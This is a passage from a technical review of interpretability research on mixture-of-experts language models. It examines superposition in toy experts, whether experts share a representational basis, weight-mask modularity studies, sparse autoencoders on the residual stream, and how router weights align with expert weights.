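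The size of this fall is uncertain because the paper defines p_e in two ways. If p_e is the probability that the router selects expert e, the values sum to k, and dividing by k gives a proper average. If p_e is the average gate weight, the values already sum to 1, so dividing by k would understate crowding in the 20-expert model by a factor of five and leave the 4-expert model's figure unchanged. This problem does not affect the fall from the dense model to the 4-expert model, because k = 1 for both models.

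The dense model's reconstruction loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than that of the mixture-of-experts models at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The mixture-of-experts models showed less superposition partly because they represented fewer features. Chaudhari and colleagues nonetheless describe the losses as comparable and conclude that interpretability need not reduce performance. The dense model also had at least four times as many dimensions available for each input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

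In a third set of experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues gave the dense and MoE models the same number of active dimensions, with two or three features and one active expert. They varied the sparsity of the features and the importance of the last one. The dense models switched abruptly between ignoring that feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. The changes were more gradual in models with several experts, and one expert usually specialised in the most important feature. The researchers conclude that it is misleading to think of an MoE as a collection of dense models.

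They call a feature monosemantic when it has little interference. This is a weaker condition than having its own neuron, because two perpendicular features can both be spread over the same two neurons.

### The same coordinates with different meanings

Low interference within each expert does little to help a researcher who doesn't know which expert was active. Suppose expert A represents feature 1 along its first hidden coordinate and expert B represents feature 3 along its first hidden coordinate. The hidden vector (0.8, 0) then means "feature 1 is 0.8" if it comes from A and "feature 3 is 0.8" if it comes from B.

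Pooling the hidden vectors therefore undoes the reduction in superposition. The three experts in the first comparison have two dimensions each, so together they represent 8 features in 6 dimensions, or 1.3 features per dimension, compared with 1.7 in the dense model. If the vectors are pooled without recording which expert produced each one, all 8 features share the same two dimensions, or 4 features per dimension. An SAE trained on the pooled vectors could not separate two features whose directions in different experts coincide.

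Nothing in the training makes the experts' hidden codes agree either. If Q is any rotation, replacing W_e with QW_e changes every hidden vector of expert e but leaves its reconstruction unchanged, because

(QW_e)ᵀ(QW_e) = W_eᵀW_e

Each expert can have its own Q. The lengths, dot products and dimensionalities also stay the same, so the paper's measures cannot be used to tell whether two experts use the same code for a feature. In the 20-expert model each hidden vector is a single number, so the only possible rotation is a change of sign. If the initial weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, two experts that both represent a feature will give it opposite signs about half the time. A pooled linear probe does worst when the codes are opposite.

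The reconstructions share a basis because the loss compares x′ with x position by position, so every expert has to return feature i in position i. A pooled probe on the output would therefore work even though a pooled probe on the hidden vectors fails for the same network and inputs.

### How many experts represent the same feature?

A feature can have different codes only if several experts represent it. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report how often experts share a feature, but some of their other results are relevant.

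In one experiment they trained networks with 100 features and 10 experts, with one expert active per input, and looked at experts that represented exactly one feature monosemantically. With standard random initialisation, such an expert processed 18% of the inputs that contained its feature. The other nine experts processed the remaining 82%, so either those experts had their own versions of the feature or the network lost it on those inputs. When the feature was the only active one, the average share rose to 67%. The router has no offset term, so its choice of expert for a single active feature doesn't depend on the feature's strength, and each expert receives either all of these inputs or none. About a third of these experts therefore never processed their own feature when it occurred alone.

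The router's starting weights matter too. When Chaudhari and colleagues set them so that each expert started with its own group of features, an expert with one monosemantic feature always processed that feature when it occurred alone, but processed only 24% of all inputs containing the feature.

In the lowest-loss version of a smaller network with two features and three experts, each feature was divided between two experts. One expert processed inputs with only feature 1, another processed inputs with only feature 2, and the third processed inputs with both. A version that sent every input to one expert had about three times the loss (0.08 compared with 0.025).

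Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a theoretical MoE with no superposition. If at most *a* features are active at once, the network can have a separate expert for every possible set of *a* features, and each expert needs only *a* dimensions. With 20 features and at most two active, this takes 190 experts, and each feature appears in 19 of them. All 190 experts would be perfectly monosemantic, but each feature could have a different code in each of its 19 experts, so reducing superposition in this way makes the shared-basis problem worse.

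### Finding functions with weight masks

In the toy MoE the designer decides where one module ends and the next begins. An ordinary network might also develop modules during training, without any boundaries in its design. To look for them, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a network, froze its weights and then learned which weights it needs for one subtask. They multiplied each weight by a mask value b_i:

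w′_i = b_i w_i, where b_i is 1 with probability σ(l_i) and 0 otherwise

Mask training changes only the numbers l_i, using examples of the subtask and a penalty that removes weights the subtask doesn't need. The surviving weights count as the module for that subtask. Inverting the mask removes the module and keeps everything else.

One experiment tested whether a network uses different weights for different functions. The network added or multiplied two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, and used the same input and output units for both operations. With only the weights selected for addition, a feedforward network solved every addition but no multiplications. Removing those weights cut accuracy to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication, so the two operations had partly separate weights. They shared weights mostly in the input and output layers.

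Another experiment tested whether a network reuses its weights when it needs the same function twice. The network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each pair. One adder could have computed both sums. The table gives accuracy for a feedforward network and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Chance accuracy is 1%.

| Weights kept | Network | a + b | c + d |
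|---|---|---|---|
| Those selected for a + b | Feedforward | 100% | 1% |
| All others | Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| Those selected for a + b | LSTM | 100% | 1% |
| All others | LSTM | 2% | 100% |

Both networks had in effect learned addition twice. The two additions were separate in the hidden layers as well as at the inputs and outputs. When Csordás and colleagues restored all the input and output weights that the full task needs and inverted the mask only in the hidden layers, the LSTM scored 16% on a + b and 97% on c + d.

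They found little reuse in image recognition either. One network learned to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed order, then in another, and so on. A new first layer alone could have undone each shuffling, but the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights while the network had free capacity. In a small network that sorted photographs into ten classes, removing the weights that only one class needed cut accuracy on that class by 40–60%.

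A mask selects one set of weights that is sufficient for a subtask, but other sets may also be sufficient. When Csordás and colleagues left the input and output layers of the addition network unmasked and removed the hidden weights selected for one pair, accuracy stayed at around 90% on both pairs. They suggest that the network contained several mostly independent subnetworks, each able to do the sum. Masks can also extract useful functions from random weights. To check whether masking had changed the computation, they masked only half of a network's layers. In nearly all cases the masked half still worked with the unmasked half, which suggests that the computation had not changed much.

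*Break It Down* (2023) uses a similar method and reports evidence that networks do split tasks into parts. Its networks learn a rule with two conditions, for example that one shape is inside another and that the two touch. The researchers look for a subnetwork that computes one condition while ignoring the other, then remove it and test the rest of the network. This is consistent with the addition result, because a network could separate two different conditions and still learn the same operation twice.

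### Matching modules to known rules

An MoE could also divide its work badly even though its modules are separate by design. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on data with a known correct division. In their simplest task, each input contains two random numbers and a label c that selects one of R rules:

y = α_c x_1 + β_c x_2

The network has R modules, and ideally each module learns one rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs: a single network without modules, a modular network whose routing depends on the whole input, one whose routing depends only on c, and one in which the researchers assign each rule to its own module.

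They measured how well the modules m matched the rules r with

S = 1 − (1/log R) Σ_{m,r} p(m, r) log [ p(m, r) / (p(m) p(r)) ]

S is 0 when each rule has its own module and 1 when the choice of module is unrelated to the rule. A separate measure of collapse, 1 − R·min p(m), is 0 when the network uses all modules equally and 1 when it leaves at least one module unused.

Across about 20,000 networks with 2 to 32 rules, the design with assigned modules usually performed best, and its advantage was greatest with many rules. Networks that learned their own routing beat the single network only slightly. Their modules matched the rules poorly, and both matching and collapse worsened with more rules. Basing the routing on c alone helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem. All of the modular designs could represent the good division, so training had failed to find it. Mittal and colleagues mention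 load balancing as a possible remedy, and most MoE language models use some form of it.

### Modules with few connections between them

Béna and Goodman studied a network with two modules and varied how strongly the modules were connected. Each module is a small recurrent network that receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The network should output one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether the two digits have the same parity. The modules can solve this if each recognises its own digit and sends the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is even or odd.

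If p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, the standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The modularity measure Q is 0 for a fully connected network and approaches 0.5 as the modules become completely separate. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used modules of 100 neurons and measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a narrow readout to recognise each digit from one module, trained weight masks for each digit, and checked how similar a module's activations remained when only one digit changed. On the readout and activation measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections remain. On the weight-mask measure, specialisation became substantial at around Q = 0.4. A network with Q = 0.35 looks highly modular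 on a wiring diagram but could show almost no specialisation.

Béna and Goodman passed each module's output through only five neurons because a wider readout could recognise the digits even when the recurrent weights were random. Five neurons can hold the identity of a digit but little else about the image.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the study with modules of 25 neurons and rescaled each accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect is 1. If A(m, d) is the rescaled accuracy with which a probe on module m recognises digit d, then

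F = ½ |A(0, 0) − A(0, 1) − A(1, 0) + A(1, 1)|

A network that solves the task ideally would score about 0.89 on this measure, not 1, because knowing whether the other digit is even or odd raises the chance of guessing that digit correctly from 10% to 20%. The trained networks showed only weak specialisation, even above Q = 0.4.

Modules specialised less when both saw both digits or when one digit helped to predict the other, and more when they had fewer neurons or fewer connections. Specialisation also changed while the network was processing an input. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, which an average over time can hide.

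### Wiring, function and code

These experiments support a distinction between separate wiring, separate functions and separate codes. Two modules have separate wiring if few connections link them, separate functions if they do different parts of the task, and separate codes if they represent the same concept in different directions.

Separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions, as the network with Q = 0.35 shows. In a fully connected network, addition and multiplication used partly different weights, so functions can also be partly separate without separate wiring. Neither property determines whether the codes differ, because rotating one expert's hidden space in the toy MoE changes its code but not its wiring or function.

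The shared-basis assumption fails only when modules use separate codes, and these studies hardly measured whether they do. Mittal and colleagues' matching score depends only on which module handles which rule, so the modules' internal codes don't affect it. Béna and Goodman trained a new readout for each module (a module-conditioned probe) and never tested one module's readout on the other. They also chose a simple correlation over a measure that can compare differently arranged representations, because they weren't comparing modules that might do the same thing with different weights.

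Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks trained on double addition fail to reuse an adder because it is hard to learn to represent both pairs of numbers in the same way. In a test of their method, they copied the first pair's input and output weights to the second pair, so that both pairs reached the hidden layers in the same code. The masks for the two sums then shared nearly all of their hidden weights, so one adder can serve both pairs if the codes match. Different codes are therefore a plausible reason for the two adders in the original network, but the test doesn't prove it, because training could also have produced two adders that read the same code.

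### How far the toy results carry over

The toy networks show that module-specific codes can occur, but not how common they are in language models. In a language model, later layers might push the experts' outputs towards a common code. The toy MoE has no later layers, and its loss fully determines the output code. A language model's loss only compares predicted words with actual ones, so its experts can encode a concept in their outputs in more ways.

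The features are also much simpler than those in text. They occur independently, whereas French words tend to occur together. *RouterInterp* (2026) examined which SAE latents best predict that a language model's router will select a given expert, and sorted the latents into about 50 clusters by similarity. On average, an expert's latents fell into 10.8 clusters in one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. These experts respond to much more varied inputs than a toy expert that specialises in one or two features.

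Some evidence from real models supports the finding that experts have less superposition. Herbst and colleagues found that in MoE experts, but not in dense models, a probe on a single neuron often works nearly as well as one on many neurons. This support is indirect, because their test depends on concepts lining up with individual neurons, while the toy study measured interference between directions. Both studies also examine one expert at a time, and an expert can be easy to read on its own even if its code differs from every other expert's.

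## What the common input holds and what the router reads from it

The toy networks had no later layers, so they could not test whether such layers push the experts towards a common code.

### The argument for a common format

All the experts in a layer read one vector, x, and add to one vector, the residual stream. The components that read the stream afterwards include attention layers, routers and the output matrix, which converts the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. All of these use the same weights for every token. Suppose expert A marks French by adding u_A to the stream and expert B by adding u_B. A later component that reads along a direction w responds equally to both only if

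w·(u_A − u_B) = 0

The two codes can therefore differ only along directions that do not affect this component. Every further component that uses information about French adds another such constraint, so the experts can differ little in how they encode a widely used concept.

The condition allows u_A and u_B to differ. Even perpendicular codes satisfy it, with w = u_A + u_B, but the component then picks up extra noise, just as a pooled probe does. The argument is therefore that training rewards aligned codes, not that the condition requires them. If a dozen components read a concept, disagreement between experts adds noise to each of them, and training can remove all of this extra noise at once by aligning the codes.

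The pressure on experts to share a code is most direct in the last layer. The output matrix has one row o_t for each token t in the vocabulary. Leaving aside the final normalisation, expert i adds g_i (o_t·E_i(x)) to the score of t. The row o_t is the same for every expert, so experts in the last layer have to share a code for the next token. Herbst and colleagues label whole experts using an approximate version of this product, with the normalisation linearised. The argument for a shared code doesn't extend to every concept, because the output matrix has no row for a concept like "this text is French".

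Attention also makes it awkward for experts to represent the same concept in private codes. It copies information between tokens through fixed matrices, so it can bring expert A's representation of "French" to a token that expert B has processed. Any component that reads the residual stream at that token then has to handle both representations.

### Later experts can be selective too

The main reply is that experts in later layers don't read every token either. If expert C processes only tokens that went through A, and expert D only tokens that went through B, then C can read u_A and D can read u_B without either picking up noise from the other's code.

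Selective decoding requires later routing to depend on earlier routing. *Beyond the Previous Layer* (2026) reports that in two MoE models, OLMoE and JetMoE, the experts selected in earlier layers help predict a layer's routing even when the predictor already has the previous layer's selections. The gain persisted with nonlinear predictors and with predictors matched for parameter count. This dependence makes selective decoding possible but isn't evidence that it happens, because French tokens could go to French-handling experts in layer after layer even if all these experts used the same code.

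Decoding a context-dependent signal doesn't strictly require selection either. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two readings of x, so one reading could detect a trace of expert A while the other reads u_A. The Othello network described earlier is dense, so it has no experts to select, yet its later layers handle a code for disc colour that flips on every move.

The reply works less well for routers and the output matrix, which read every token linearly. We would therefore expect common codes for the information these components use, and possibly private codes for information that only a few later experts use.

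Two studies bear indirectly on the mixture. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirmed that in two Granite MoE models, as in a dense model, the layer's output is simply added to the residual stream. The study's method of comparing pairs of inputs worked unchanged on the stream, but it had to be dropped inside the layer because the router may send paired inputs to different experts, whose neurons don't correspond.

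*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) found that in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek models, the expert the router selects explains more of the residual representation than the highest-scoring alternative. But the experts already chosen for the token had covered some of the directions that either candidate could add. Experts that work together therefore use some of the same directions, though they could assign different meanings to them.

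### A basis that drifts between layers

Interpretability researchers have already dealt with a changing basis in dense models, where it changes with depth. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced on the forum LessWrong in 2020, takes the residual stream r_l after an intermediate layer l and applies the output matrix W_out as if l were the last layer:

p_l = softmax(W_out norm(r_l))

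Here norm is the final normalisation, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The result estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at layer l. This estimate makes sense only if layer l already uses the same directions as the last layer.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues (2023) drops that assumption. It first passes the stream through a learned matrix A_l and offset b_l, with a separate pair for each layer:

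p_l = softmax(W_out norm(A_l r_l + b_l))

If directions kept their meaning throughout the model, A_l could be close to the identity matrix and applying it would help little. In practice, the tuned lens usually predicts the model's final output better than the logit lens, especially in early layers. This is consistent with a basis that drifts with depth, but the learned map can also improve predictions by approximating what later layers usually add.

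A concept's direction can drift across layers even though layers only add to the residual stream. A layer can write the concept along a new direction and cancel the old version by adding its negative. An expert could do the same, but only for the tokens it processes.

A tuned lens has one map per layer, so it still assumes that all experts in a layer share a basis. Sparse autoencoders usually make the same assumption, because researchers train them separately for each layer but on tokens from all experts together.

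### What dictionaries and probes recover from the residual stream

The largest release of this kind is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in which the Qwen team published SAEs for every layer of seven models. Two of the seven are MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each of their layers has one dictionary with 32,768 latents, 50 of them active per token, and another with 131,072 latents, 100 of them active. The dense models' dictionaries have 16 latents per dimension of the residual stream, while the larger MoE dictionaries have 64. The Qwen team made them wider to capture finer detail. The extra width would also leave more room for several versions of a concept, but width alone doesn't show whether the dictionaries contain them.

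Some of the most detailed tests of the release's applications use dense models. In one, the team looked for latents that fire more often on toxic text than on clean text. With no further training, a few of these latents classified English text with an F1 score above 0.90. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) The latents found in English also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. When the team searched for toxic latents in each language separately, the sets overlapped most for related languages and in the middle layers.

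Toxicity has partly language-specific latents even in models without experts. A researcher who found the same pattern in an MoE model would need to compare it with a dense model of similar size before attributing it to the experts, even though routing also varies with language.

*RouterInterp*, by Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, reports how well residual-stream SAEs reconstruct activations in two MoE models. OLMoE-1B-7B uses 8 of its 64 experts per layer, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32. In OLMoE, explained variance fell from 0.99 at layer 3 to 0.78 at layer 15. In gpt-oss-20b, with 128 active SAE latents, it fell from 0.96 at layer 4 to 0.81 at layer 16, then rose to 0.88 at layer 20.

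A dictionary that pools all experts can therefore capture most of the stream. The decline in OLMoE is consistent with each layer's experts adding more private codes, but the recovery in gpt-oss-20b is not, and deeper layers may be harder to reconstruct for other reasons. The stream also contains the token embeddings and the outputs of all attention layers so far, so an SAE could reconstruct most of it well while missing differences between experts.

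Preprocessing complicates comparisons between such figures. Before training, the Qwen team removed activations with extremely large norms, which occurred mostly in two of the dense models, often at the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested six of the released SAEs on the dense model Qwen3-8B-Base and noted that the exact removal threshold is unspecified.

The outputs that experts add to the stream would be cleaner to examine. Zhuo and colleagues train one dictionary on the sum of these outputs, while *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) gives each expert its own small dictionary.

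The experiment described earlier, which compares pooled, module-conditioned and shuffled-module probes on the same activations, would be the informative one for probes. There seems to be no published comparison of pooled and expert-conditioned probes in an MoE language model yet, although it would be easy to miss one among so many new papers. Without that comparison, an ordinary probe's success on the residual stream is weak evidence about the experts, because the stream may hold a spare copy of the information.

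### Routing adds no information to the input

The router's decision is another possible source of information about a concept, but the router computes it from x. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, call expert usage a deterministic function of the hidden states. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another,

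I(c; S, g) ≤ I(c; x)

for any concept c. The selected set S and gate weights g can't contain anything about the text that x lacks.

Routing usually discards much of the information in the router's input. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts at one layer can convey at most about 40 bits per token. The information still adds up over many layers and tokens, and Wang and colleagues mention security research that treats expert selections as a way users' queries could leak. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) used a linear classifier on OLMoE's pattern of selections across layers to identify each prompt's type of task with high accuracy.

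Can a probe on routing do better than a probe on x? With the raw scores z = W_r x, a linear probe cannot, at least with unlimited data. Any weighted sum of the scores is also a weighted sum of the coordinates of x:

a·z = (W_rᵀ a)·x

But the router's selection is nonlinear, which can make a concept easier to read. In the earlier example, a concept c has the sign of a product, here (h·x)(v·x), so a linear probe on x can miss it. If the router sends tokens with positive h·x to expert 1 and the rest to expert 2, a module-conditioned probe can use v·x for the first group and −v·x for the second, because the routing already gives the sign of h·x.

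If a module-conditioned probe beats a pooled one at the layer's input, that would show that the concept's code in x varies with context. This layer's experts haven't run yet, so the result would not be evidence about them.

After the experts have run, the record of the router's decision can add information, because the summed output y doesn't show which experts produced it.

### Why router and expert weights learn from the same inputs

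The router's choice may also be related to what the selected expert computes. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derive such a relation from the training updates. Let q_i be expert i's row of the router matrix, w_ij the row of W_up for neuron j in that expert, and δ = ∂L/∂y the gradient of the loss L with respect to the layer's output. For the Qwen3-type layer described earlier, the gradients are

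∂L/∂q_i = g_i (δ·E_i(x) − δ·y) x

∂L/∂w_ij = g_i (δ·d_ij) s_ij x

where d_ij is the neuron's output direction and s_ij is the Swish value by which the neuron multiplies w_ij·x. The rows of W_gate have gradients of the same form with a different number in front.

Each gradient is a number times x. The number for the router indicates whether expert i's output helped more than the weighted average of the selected experts. If it did, training moves q_i towards x. The number for the neuron indicates whether a larger contribution from that neuron would have helped. If the router doesn't select expert i, g_i = 0 and neither set of weights receives an update from the language-modelling loss. Over training, the router row and the expert's input weights therefore both accumulate multiples of the same tokens' vectors.

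In any linear layer, the gradient of a weight row points along the layer's input x. A router row and its expert are special in that they share both the input and the selection of tokens. Their weights may still not align, because the scalars multiplying x in their gradients differ and may have opposite signs. For example, if the router accumulates x_1 + x_2 and a neuron accumulates x_1 − x_2, the results are perpendicular whenever the two inputs have equal length. Ahrac and colleagues also note that AdamW, the optimiser they used for their models, rescales each coordinate separately and so changes the direction of the updates. They conclude that the shared history is a reason to expect alignment but doesn't guarantee it.

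To look for alignment, they ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,000 English Wikipedia article titles. In all three models, when the router gave a selected expert a higher score, the vectors W_gate x and W_up x inside that expert tended to be longer. Comparing selected experts with unselected ones on the same tokens gave less consistent results. The table shows the average difference in length, in standard deviations, and the number of layers where it was positive.

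| Model | Difference in W_gate x | Layers | Difference in W_up x | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | 16 of 16 | +0.292 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | 22 of 40 | +0.281 | 39 of 40 |

OLMoE shows the predicted pattern throughout. The other two show it clearly in only one of the two matrices, and not the same one.

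### Removing the router's direction

A correlation between scores and lengths doesn't show that an expert uses what its router row detects. Ahrac and colleagues tested this by intervening in OLMoE, one layer at a time. They let the router select experts as usual and kept the gate weights fixed. Then they removed from each selected expert's input the component along that expert's router row:

x′ = x − (q̂_i·x) q̂_i

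where q̂_i is q_i scaled to length 1. For comparison, they removed each of 32 directions perpendicular to q_i, which they derived from the same expert's gate and up weights. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control did.

Some controls had effects well above the median. The router's direction had the largest effect of all 33 directions in only one layer. It ranked second in seven layers and between third and eleventh in another seven. In the remaining layer, removing it slightly lowered the loss, so it ranked last. Router directions clearly matter more than a typical direction from the expert's weights, but in most layers at least one control direction mattered more than the router's.

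Some of the extra damage may also come from removing more of the input. The router selects expert i because q_i·x is large compared with the other experts' scores, so tokens that reach the expert may well have an unusually large component along q_i. The experiment removed the whole projection in every case and did not match the amounts removed.

The result suggests that experts read a common input along partly different directions. This is compatible with a common code in x, because two experts can read different parts of the same representation, just as two probes can.

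### What the balancing loss does to router directions

Many MoE models balance their load with an extra loss. A standard version for N experts is

L_balance = N Σ_i f_i P_i

where f_i is the fraction of assignments that go to expert i and P_i is the expert's average probability under a softmax over all N scores. Because P_i depends on every score, each token now sends a multiple of x to every router row, including the rows of experts that didn't process it. If the inputs have a nonzero average, all the rows can accumulate a component along it.

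Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with the balancing loss and one that balanced its experts with adjustable offsets, which affect only selection and send no gradient to the router. At three layers, the average cosine between router rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it. The comparison doesn't isolate the balancing loss, because the first model also had the router z-loss, a second penalty that acts on the scores.

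They argue that the higher cosines leave the router with less expert-specific signal. This doesn't follow from the cosines alone. Write each row as a shared part m plus a part of its own, q_i = m + p_i. The scores are then

z_i = m·x + p_i·x

and m·x is the same for every expert. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the selection nor the gate weights. What matters is the size of the parts p_i. If 64 rows have equal length and an average cosine of 0.63, the shared part accounts for about 64% of their squared length. The other 36% still determines the routing, and could be as large in absolute terms as in a model with lower cosines. Anyone comparing router directions should subtract their average first.

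Wang and colleagues use the same property in a proof about a simplified balancing loss. They model each input as a shared vector μ plus an individual part, and show that nearly perfect balance requires every router row to have about the same dot product with μ. The shared vector then doesn't affect which experts the router selects.

In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, tokens' hidden states were found to become more similar with depth, while the router's outputs stop becoming more similar after layer 11. The router's rows have only a small component along the main direction that the hidden states share. No such suppression was seen in Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained without a balancing loss, but that model also used a different optimiser, so the balancing loss may not explain the difference.

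One study finds that the loss adds a shared component to the router rows, while the other finds that routers suppress the shared direction. Both findings satisfy the proof's condition that the rows have equal dot products with μ, because those products can be equal whether they are all large or all near zero.

*Beyond Magnitude* (Xiros, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) deals with the shared part in the router, which scores an expert by how much better the token matches it than a running average of the layer's hidden states does. Compared with standard routing, this raised average accuracy on nine reasoning benchmarks by 0.67 to 1.69 points with one active expert and by 1.38 to 1.77 points with two. Its routing boundaries also aligned more closely with linguistic structure.

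### Predicting the router from a shared dictionary

The router is a kind of pooled linear probe, since it applies the same row q_i to every token. Its decisions can therefore depend only on what can be read from x along fixed directions, although a single direction may combine several versions of a concept. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point to defend explaining routing with SAEs, which also assume linear codes.

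They trained one classifier per expert to predict from SAE latents whether the router would select that expert. The latents came from the residual stream before the layer's attention block, so the classifiers had no access to what attention added before routing. Two baselines used only counts of how often each token, or each pair of consecutive tokens, went to each expert. Two others kept only the largest entries of the residual stream, either in the ordinary coordinates or along its principal components, with as many entries as the SAE has active latents. The scores are F1 averaged over experts.

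| Predictor | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Pairs of tokens | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest coordinates | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| SAE latents | 0.740 | 0.730 |

Across the five layers of gpt-oss-20b tested, the same kind of SAE scored between 0.44 and 0.79, so the figure of 0.73 is not typical of every layer. At layer 16, where reconstruction was worst, the largest coordinates scored higher than the latents (0.56 compared with 0.44).

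The comparison matches the number of active entries but not the size of the classifiers. The SAE for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 latents, about 45 times as many as the stream has coordinates, so the classifiers that use them have correspondingly more weights. Knowing which 128 latents are active also reveals much more than knowing which 128 coordinates are largest. The result shows that the latents make a good sparse description of what the router reads, but not that ordinary linear probes fail, because a probe on the full vector x could copy the router's row.

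### Do experts specialise in unrelated things?

Lasy and colleagues use the latents to compare two accounts of what experts do. In the account they call domain specialisation, each expert handles one coherent subject, such as medicine. In superposed specialisation, which they name after superposition in neurons, each expert handles a set of unrelated narrow topics.

Their test starts from the margin by which an expert is selected,

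margin_i = z_i − τ_i

where τ_i is the score the expert has to beat. For each latent, they estimate how much its removal would reduce the margin, and favour latents that support the expert mainly on tokens that actually go to it. They take the top 20 latents for each expert and group them into the 50 or so clusters mentioned earlier, using descriptions written by a language model.

According to Lasy and colleagues, domain specialisation would put all 20 latents in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The observed average in gpt-oss-20b is 11.3. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts retain some thematic coherence but cover many disjoint topics. For example, one expert responds to C/C++ preprocessor directives and also to herbs and spices.

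The count depends on a selection rule that lets each latent belong to at most one expert, the one for which it scores highest. If a "Python code" latent and several similar latents all support experts 3 and 7, the rule divides them between the two experts, and latents on other subjects fill the rest of each list. Both experts would then look more varied than they are. The effect could be small, because a dictionary of 131,072 latents has many candidates for the 640 places on the lists of 32 experts. Repeating the count with shared latents allowed would show how large the effect is.

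Because of the same rule, the lists can't be used to find how many experts respond to one concept. A latent for French that supports five experts appears on only one list. Without the missing information, one can't tell where module-specific codes for French could arise.

Both reference points also rest on assumptions that may not hold. A medical expert could have latents for anatomy, diseases and procedures in three separate clusters, so an expert with a coherent subject need not have a count of 1. This weakens the case against coherent subjects. The figure of 16.6 assumes that all 50 clusters are the same size. If five of them contained half of all latents, random assignment would give about 13.4. That is much closer to the observed value, which suggests that experts may be nearly as mixed as random assignment would make them.

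Other evidence in the paper supports the mixed picture without relying on the rule. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code, through gpt-oss-20b. For each source, most experts received its tokens no more often than those tokens occur in the whole collection. A few experts received tokens from particular sources much more often, but experts dedicated to a single source were rare.

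The claim that experts mix subjects, at least as people would name them, seems well supported. The explanation by analogy with superposition is less secure. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics share an expert because they rarely occur together and so interfere little. They also suggest load balancing within small batches as a cause, as *ST-MoE* did for languages. Both would raise the number of clusters, so the count can't distinguish between them. The count also doesn't show how the expert represents the topics internally.

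### How well the explanations predict routing

A description of an expert is useful if it helps someone predict when the router will select it. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues gave a language model 45 latents and passages where each latent was active, including some where the router selected the expert and some where it didn't. The model wrote a single explanation of the expert from this material. A second model then used the explanation to judge 15 passages that activated the expert and 85 that did not.

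The explanations had an average F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for lists of common tokens. Answering "active" every time would score 0.26. Explanations written from passages that activate the expert, without grouping them by SAE latent, scored 0.42, so the SAE accounts for 0.07 of the 0.19 improvement over the token lists. On OLMoE, the explanations scored 0.60 and the token lists 0.34.

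The conference abstract of *RouterInterp* reported a gain of 77% over prior methods, while the October 2026 version reports a gain of about 65% over methods based on token statistics on gpt-oss-20b. Even the better explanations leave much unexplained. With the sparser SAE, 47% of the activations they predicted were correct, and they identified 64% of the passages that activated the expert.

### Routing follows the geometry of the hidden states

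Wang and colleagues have a simpler account of why experts resist labelling. The router is a linear map, so two tokens with similar inputs get similar scores. Let Π project onto the few directions along which a model's inputs vary most. For two inputs x_1 and x_2,

‖W_r x_1 − W_r x_2‖ ≤ ‖W_r Π‖ ‖Π(x_1 − x_2)‖ + ‖W_r (I − Π)(x_1 − x_2)‖

The last term covers the remaining directions and is small if the inputs vary little along them. In five MoE models, tokens with similar hidden states got similar scores, as the bound implies.

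Wang and colleagues' results support their claim that similar hidden states are sufficient to explain similar expert usage, but not their claim that this similarity is necessary. Tokens with very different hidden states sometimes got similar router scores, which is possible because the router ignores most directions in the input.

Ahrac and colleagues built a router without trainable weights, and its results suggest that routing depends largely on how similar a token is to the inputs each expert has already processed. The router keeps a running average of each expert's inputs and sends each token to the experts whose averages are closest in direction, with offsets for balance. Training perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 2.6% higher than with a learned router balanced by offsets (15.40 compared with 15.01). Predictions worsened mainly for rare tokens and for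 tokens near the boundary between experts. In this one small model, the learned router evidently does only slightly more than average its inputs.

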